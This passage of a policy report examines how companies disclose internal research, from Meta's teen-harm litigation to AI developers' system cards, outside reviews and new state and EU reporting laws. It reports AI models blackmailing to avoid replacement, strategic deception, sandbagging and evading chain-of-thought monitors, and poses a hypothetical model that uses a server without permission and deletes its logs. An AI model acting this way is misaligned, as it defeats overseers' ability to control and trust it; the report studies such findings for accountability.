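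In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, but said she was not deciding whether it had. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate" discussions between lawyers and their client, according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

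Two California judges read the same documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal ruling by Magistrate Judge Peter Kang, who held that advice to destroy evidence would not be privileged but found that nobody had destroyed any. The lawyers had discussed changing a study proposal, but the researchers kept its wording. The presentation slides did change, but Meta still had the earlier versions. Kang let Meta withhold the lawyers' advice but ordered it to produce the versions from before and after, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. In May he again refused to apply the exception, this time to messages about a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims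 in social media MDL* (2026).

A California state court went further, holding that the privilege covers advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes this passage. Opponents can tell a jury that a company dropped a study, but they cannot see the advice that led it to do so.

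In their brief supporting Meta's challenge to Williams's ruling, the two business groups argued that her reasoning would expose ordinary legal advice, such as a warning not to present one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. In July 2026, the District's Court of Appeals refused to intervene because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) records. That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not mean that the appeals court agreed with Williams.

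Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine, so it is established that lawyers advised its researchers to limit and change their work. It is still only alleged that the advice led to a crime or a fraud. Kang's solution works only for research that somebody started. If a lawyer persuades a team not to propose a study, there is no earlier version to produce.

### Did exposure reduce the research?

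If bad results can leak or end up in court, a company has less reason to look for them, as in the economic models of mandatory disclosure. Some evidence suggests that Meta became more cautious. According to press accounts of the virtual reality documents, the company changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that privilege would protect their communications, or write up their findings more vaguely. In a message quoted in the plaintiffs' brief, an employee objected to calling a study MYST because an acronym would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks".

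Meta nevertheless continued its research. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and 85% of the American ones said that social media could be addictive. In 2023 it started MYST, which followed 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, although a legal dispute delayed the study until senior managers resolved it. Early results showed that 28% of the teenagers had trouble controlling their use. In 2023 Meta also surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries about loss of control. Meta said in 2025 that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since the start of 2022. That figure does not show how many proposals the lawyers rejected or narrowed, or how many of the results were available to people outside the company.

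It is unclear whether fear of leaks drove Meta's changes to its teams. In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, roughly two dozen people who assessed the possible harms of new products. Two months later it announced 11,000 layoffs across the company, so it may have had other reasons for disbanding the team. Meta had also shelved the proposed audit of addictive features and ended Project Mercury before Haugen took any documents to the press.

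The evidence therefore suggests that exposure made Meta's research more guarded, but it can't show that exposure reduced the number of studies, because nobody outside the company has a year-by-year count. Meta also did not become more open about the studies it ran. The plaintiffs say that it never disclosed the results of MYST or the 12-country survey. The leak and the lawsuits came close together, so it is difficult to tell which affected the researchers more.

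### Shaping the record without fraud

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe four ways a company can mislead the public without faking results: burying unwelcome findings, publishing mainly welcome ones, designing studies that are unlikely to detect harm, and funding outside researchers whose approach already suits the company.

Meta has published studies suggesting that Facebook helps people grieve, live longer and vote. They may all be correct, but a reader who sees only these will get too favourable a picture. Meta's choice of statistic can have the same effect. It reported that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm, while in an internal 2021 survey of nearly 250,000 users, 6.7% said they had seen self-harm or suicide content within a week. The school districts call the 0.05% figure misleading, and a parent would probably find the survey figure more useful, but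 both could be right. If one post in 2,000 breaks the rules, a user who sees 140 posts in a week has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one that does.

Study design is harder for outsiders to judge. In the 2020 election experiment, leaving Facebook was followed by a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a *p-value* of 0.015. If leaving had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 1.5% of the time. But researchers who measure many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. The *q-value*, which corrects for this, was 0.076, meaning that if the researchers accepted every result at least this strong, an estimated 7.6% would be false positives.

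| Standard applied to the result | Figure tested | Cut-off | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's research on benefits to well-being | 0.015 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Meta's research on benefits to voter turnout | 0.015 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Collaboration on possible harms to the 2020 election | 0.076 (corrected) | 0.05 | No |

The study would count as showing that Facebook changed how people voted under either standard that Meta's researchers had used for benefits, but not under the one they had used for possible harms. Even the corrected figure would have passed the cut-off used for well-being.

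This does not prove that anyone chose the stricter standard to hide an effect. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, different teams ran the studies, and the election researchers published both figures. The lenient standard used for benefits is scientifically weaker. But a reader who compared only the conclusions would think Facebook's benefits were better established than its effects on elections, partly because the benefits had to meet a lower standard.

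Meta also took 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. One of the studies did not disclose these measures when it was published, so its reviewers could not take them into account. In a more recent project, four outside teams will receive Meta's data on teenagers but cannot ask which posts the teenagers saw. They therefore could not detect the difference that Meta's own research had found, where eating-disorder-related content made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw and 3.3% of what others saw.

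Funding can bias the record even when every researcher is honest. If a company supports only people who study users' behaviour, the literature will gradually cover users' mistakes more than the platform's design. Readers often cannot allow for this. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who received its grants or fellowships, but a search reported in one paper found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The gap does not measure how many recipients failed to disclose, because the first figure counts people and the second counts publications. The paper also identifies several academics who reported industry funding and then declared that they had no competing interests.

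### Data access and audits in Europe

Researchers who rely on platforms to share data voluntarily may wait a long time and receive poor data. Those who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for data and discovered only after publishing several papers that it left out a large share of users. Meta has also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow what spread on its platforms.

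The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must let qualified researchers use publicly accessible data, and give researchers vetted by a national regulator access to non-public data. Every year they must also assess the risks they create, including risks to minors and to mental health, and pay an independent auditor to check whether they are meeting their duties under the Act. They must publish the assessment and the audit report but may remove confidential information.

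The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The platforms choose and pay the auditors, who check compliance with the Act and do not search company files for unpublished studies. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get the public data the Act entitles them to. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access.

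The detailed rules on access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025. Researchers can ask for the results of a platform's experiments on new features, which brings the Act closer than any American law to opening up internal research. A platform can seek to change a request if providing the data would endanger its security or trade secrets. To help researchers know what to ask for, the rules require each platform to publish an overview of the data it holds. This overview can omit particular experiments, unlike the indexes that Minnesota's lawyers won from the tobacco companies, which listed individual documents.

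## What AI developers have published by choice, 2019 to 2026

AI developers have published some of the worst results of their own safety tests without being forced to by a leak or subpoena. They also choose which results to publish, when, and in how much detail, and outsiders can check only some of what they publish.

### From model cards to system cards

In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the *model card*, a one- or two-page description of what a machine-learning model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A month later, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the full model because it feared misuse. It released the model in stages over the next nine months and reported what it learned about the risks.

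Early model cards dealt mainly with accuracy and bias. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, also described how more than 50 outside experts had tested the model for dangers such as help with chemical weapons. By May 2025, Anthropic's card for its Claude 4 models was 120 pages long. The developer still chooses the tests and writes the report on them. Outsiders can repeat some of the tests on a model that is on sale, though rarely with its safeguards removed, but they can't repeat them on the earlier versions that the developer examined during training.

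### Promises to governments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more companies had joined a year later. The companies promised to test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

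*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

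All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk the commitments name, or that they shared non-public information with the government. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

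Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the company itself had published, and just one of the eight commitments required publication, so a company could score zero without breaking its promise. A company also has good reason not to describe exactly how it guards its model weights. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many of them because their models produced neither. The scores therefore measure how much the companies had shown the public, which may be more or less than they had done. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in 2025, but the commitments still stand.

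At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies explaining how they would test for severe risks and what they would do about them, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, leaving eight of the 20 without one. Nine of the 12 policies set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and eight describe conditions under which the company would halt development.

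These policies partly serve the purpose of a clinical trial register, because outsiders can learn from them roughly which tests to expect. But a company doesn't have to register each test before running it, and all 12 policies allow for revision, so a company could move a threshold that its next model was about to cross. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow such a policy. Much of what the companies promised in Seoul is therefore no longer voluntary for those the law covers.

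### Bad news that developers published themselves

The best-known unfavourable finding comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained that the testers had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and that Claude strongly preferred to plead with its managers when it could.

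The same card contains less famous findings that reflect worse on Anthropic. Early versions of the model would readily plan terrorist attacks if their instructions told them to, and Anthropic fixed this partly by restoring training data it had accidentally left out. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found more strategic deception in it than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company.

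Anthropic published this advice in full. It then changed the training, but had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so it relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the model behaved roughly like others in use. Readers could therefore learn about the problem from an independent tester, but had only Anthropic's word that it was fixed.

No law required Anthropic to publish any of this in May 2025, and the press response was not encouraging. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the emails were fictional, but many people read only the headline. Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025) quotes others saying that the model "will scheme" and reports that people on social media said the results would make users distrust both Claude and Anthropic. Goldman worried that other companies would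 respond by publishing less.

A month later Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. The programmer Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that the company emphasised that the problem was not unique to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and a Google model shared the highest blackmail rate, 96%, according to Nolan (2025) in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*. By then Anthropic had already received most of the bad publicity for a weakness that its rivals' models shared. The company also released its test code so that anyone could repeat the experiment.

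It is hard to tell how much this candour harmed Anthropic. Goldman reports embarrassment rather than lost customers, and a reputation for openness may help the company sell to cautious businesses. Michael Gerstenhaber, who led its AI platform product, told her that Anthropic wanted to press other developers to improve. The tests were also artificial, which made them easier to publish than an account of a failure in real use.

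Developers monitor their AI agents partly by reading the agents' *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that this works less well for Astra than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers asked it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

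OpenAI added that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitors, and that it had found no hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It also said that Astra behaved better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But if the monitors flag misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, a model that leaves out incriminating text would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better.

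OpenAI's announcement was less voluntary than Anthropic's. By September 2026, SB 53 required OpenAI to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk when it released a model, and the ability to evade monitoring arguably belongs in such a summary. But the law doesn't mention chains of thought, and OpenAI could probably have complied with a much vaguer statement. The full system card was blunter than the overview. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, it described a "substantial decrease".

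OpenAI was slower to disclose a related fact about Astra's design. A few days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model was *looped*. An ordinary model writes out each step of its reasoning and reads it back. A looped model also passes intermediate results repeatedly through the same layers without turning them into text, which saves computing power but leaves that part of the reasoning unreadable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

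Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said they had limited the looping so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to the design, and promised to share more details later. Until OpenAI shares them, outsiders can't test whether the design contributed to the drop the company reported.

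### Inviting rivals and reviewers to look

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine human oversight. The testers turned off some safeguards outside the models.

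Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than its own. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some "concerning behavior", mostly related to misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. OpenAI (2025) said that GPT-5, which it had since launched, was much less prone to flattery and to making things up.

A rival has commercial reasons to look for faults, so its praise is more credible than a company's praise of itself. But both companies had to agree to the exercise, and it covered only models already available to the public.

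Anthropic has let outsiders see unpublished material for its *risk reports*. A risk report sets out the company's argument that the remaining danger is acceptable, whereas a system card mainly lists tests and their results. The first risk report, a 2025 pilot, covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that helped cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed the report using both redacted and unredacted drafts, and Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions. The reviewers had to assume that many of those answers were given in good faith, and they didn't think the process would withstand a developer that tried to game it.

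METR then reviewed two of Anthropic's reports in 2026. The first covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that some parts needed more analysis. METR also discussed the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. That discussion helps ordinary readers if they trust METR, because they can't see the removed passages themselves.

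The second review concerned the risks of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating this work was very low. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) questioned the survey evidence behind that argument, because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

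Outside reviews of this kind can be well informed and still out of date. METR (2026) published this one in May, about three months after the date of Anthropic's report. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report's argument nor the review applied to it.

Outside review also still depends on an invitation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi (2026) notes that the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should next time.

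### Late, missing and partial test results

Developers have sometimes released a model before its safety documents, or without any. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later. Goldman quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over that release, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A few months later, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in GPT-4.1 and one other OpenAI model.

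A system card can appear on time and still leave out one of two important safety tests. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, it may not know how, or it may know and refuse only because of its safeguards, which a jailbreak could get around. Testing the model without safeguards shows what it could do in the worst case, while testing it with them shows how well they work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked which of these tests developers had reported for models that mostly date from 2024.

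| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| Anthropic Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, as thresholds crossed or not | No |
| Google Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, without refusal rates |
| Meta Llama 3.1 (chemical and biological risks) | One sentence that doesn't specify which | One sentence that doesn't specify which |
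| Alibaba Qwen-2 | No | A brief check of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | No |

Only OpenAI reported both properly. Developers also described their test models in different terms. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused, and Meta ran hacking tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused some requests. Independent testers mostly examined models with their safeguards on, possibly because the developers gave them no other version. These details may be out of date, but the question of which model version produced each result still applies to any system card.

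The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford University hosts, covers much more than safety. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, the model itself and its effects on society. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

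The drop in the overall average score exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers scored four companies for the first time, all poorly, and some of the best performers of 2024 were no longer in the index. The nine companies that appeared in both years fell only from about 55 to 49 on average. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, so part of this smaller fall may come from stricter scoring. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, which is a clearer sign of reluctance.

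The index found that most companies disclosed tests of their models' risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

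### What companies let their researchers publish

Scientists at AI companies expect to publish their own papers, apart from the system cards the companies issue. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and now required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had become especially wary of papers that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than their rivals. The report relies almost entirely on unnamed current and former employees. DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to research. A person close to the company, also unnamed, said it still published hundreds of papers a year and did not block work on security flaws.

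Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and wrote that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. He had helped write some of those rules and thought a company could reasonably have them. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left in 2025, praised the amount of safety work at OpenAI but said that much of it was unpublished and that the company should do more to release it. A former policy researcher, speaking anonymously, said it had become much harder to publish about a problem without also offering a solution.

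In December 2025 WIRED reported a similar dispute over economic research at OpenAI. Four unnamed sources said the company had grown reluctant to publish research showing that AI could harm the economy, for example by eliminating jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left after telling colleagues the team was drifting from analysis towards advocacy. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was now a leading actor in the world. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

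These accounts show that companies review research for its commercial and political effects. They don't show how many safety findings the reviews have stopped, since delaying a paper about training methods is different from suppressing a test result. Researchers at Anthropic have said, also anonymously, that they are generally free to publish and that the main obstacle is the time it takes to write up the work.

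OpenAI also restricted what people could say after they left. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or disclose that the promise existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

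Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. This account rests on contracts that reporters could read, unlike the accounts of publication limits. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. In July 2024 unnamed whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other contracts had discouraged staff from speaking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

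### Findings that only rivals hear about

The Frontier Model Forum set up legal and technical arrangements so that its six members could share findings under their 2025 agreement without exposing trade secrets or breaking competition law. The Forum argues that companies will share less if they expect a regulator to punish them for what they reveal.

Members decide what to contribute, and the agreement limits how recipients can use it. Permitted uses include improving safeguards, tests, monitoring and safety research, but not informing the public. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at its members. It gives no examples and doesn't say how many findings they shared, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

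Keeping a working jailbreak secret makes sense because a company can use it to repair its safeguards before criminals learn of it. Secrecy is harder to defend for findings about dangerous capabilities. A developer could disclose that a model has become better at helping people make biological weapons without explaining how, and governments and the public need that warning at least as much as rival companies do. The Forum wants to add more developers and is considering how to share information with governments.

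## Reporting laws for frontier AI, 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025, no American law written for AI required a developer to tell the government about a danger it had found in its own model. A 2023 executive order had made companies report the results of red-team tests to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026. Developers now have to report some findings they could previously keep private, though the most sensitive reports go to an authority and are not made public.

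### From a vetoed bill to SB 53

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirements for safety procedures before training, annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, and the ability to shut a model down completely, as well as its penalties based on the cost of computing.

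Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which included tobacco as a case study, came out in June 2025. The experts recommended gathering evidence through public disclosure, outside testing, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They did not propose particular safety standards because they thought governments needed better evidence first. Under this approach, which became known as "trust but verify", companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

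SB 53 turned much of this advice into law. In the bill's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. It concluded that reporting had to become mandatory and standardised because not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*.

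### What California requires

SB 53 covers developers from the moment they start training a frontier model, but most of its duties fall on the large ones.

The statute requires large developers to publish a safety policy, which it calls a *frontier AI framework*. The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. The company decides what to promise on each topic, but breaking its own framework is a violation, so a cautious lawyer might advise making few specific promises. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

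Developers must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller companies have to include little more than the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

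A developer must report incidents to Cal OES within 15 days. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident report form has only four items: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

Cal OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The statute contains no similar permission for the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Starting in 2027, an anonymised annual report goes to the legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

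Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of SB 53, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, and a far smaller share for the market leaders. The fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they don't.

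### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, or replace its whole text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, settled on a law that uses much of California's wording but keeps several of New York's own provisions. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

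The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can share them, along with the summaries of risk from internal use, with any other government body. The documents remain exempt from public records requests even after they are shared. Only government bodies gain access to incident reports under the law, although the sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, describes it as expanding access to them.

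New York's framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) also requires each large developer to file a statement naming its major owners and a contact person before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Fees on the developers pay for the office. It can write its own rules and may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including information after an incident, so New York could make more information public without passing another law. The office's first annual report is due from January 2028.

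Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, which large developers must arrange from January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published, but the developer can restrict this access to its own premises and forbid copying or note-taking.

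The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. The report will be the first document under any of the state laws in which an outsider tells the public whether the developer kept its promises.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers compliance with section 10, which deals with frameworks, model reports and summaries of risk from internal use. It does not cover section 15, which requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. An auditor would check whether a company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but does not have to check whether it reported them to the state.

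### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI developers, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and it may get more requests for information.

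Signatories must report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, by a deadline that depends on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

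These reports contain much more than California's short statement. The company must identify the root cause, describe the chain of events and explain what it has done in response. If the incident is still unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Commission can also demand documents and information from a developer and test its model if the answers are not enough. It gained the power to enforce these demands in August 2026 and made its first requests that month. Cal OES has no equivalent power under SB 53, so it depends on what developers decide to send. A European official who suspects a problem can ask about it even if the company never classified it as an incident. But the answers are confidential, and signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to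 assess or reduce serious risks.

| Law | Incident reports | What else only the authority gets | Maximum penalty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | To Cal OES within 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | The safety framework, a report on each released model, and anonymised incident information from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | To the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A more detailed framework, a report on each released model, a list of developers, and anonymised incident information from 2028 |
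| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | To the emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours | Summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | A report on each released model, a list of developers, the framework and redacted audit from 2028, and anonymised incident information by 2029 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Full frameworks and model reports, and whatever the Commission demands | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |

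### An invented case: the model that deleted its logs

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model to write code internally. An engineer discovers that the model ran commands on a server it had no permission to use and then deleted the log entries for those commands. Nobody had asked it to do this, no test was under way, and nobody was hurt.

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost identical words, so the result in this case is much the same under each. The table is based on the assumption that all three are in force.

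| Rule | Does it apply? | Who gets a report? | What does a citizen learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophic risk | No, because there was no harm | Nobody | Nothing |
| State laws: deception that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring | Only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Cal OES within 15 days, and the New York and Illinois authorities within 72 hours | At most, that the anonymised annual report includes such an incident |
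| State laws: imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| State laws: summary of risk from internal use | Yes, if the developer assessed the risk | The same authorities, usually every three months | Nothing |
| State laws: report on a released model | Only if the developer releases the model | Everyone | A summary of the risk assessment, which may not mention the logs |
| Illinois: yearly audit | Yes, from 2028 | The auditor, who reports to the company | Possibly that the company broke its own framework, if it does not redact that passage |
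| EU: serious incident report | Probably not | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU: model report | Only if the developer releases the model in the EU | The AI Office | Possibly a summary |

Any urgent reporting duty depends on the second row. The model deceived its developer and defeated the monitoring outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The remaining question is whether its behaviour shows a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

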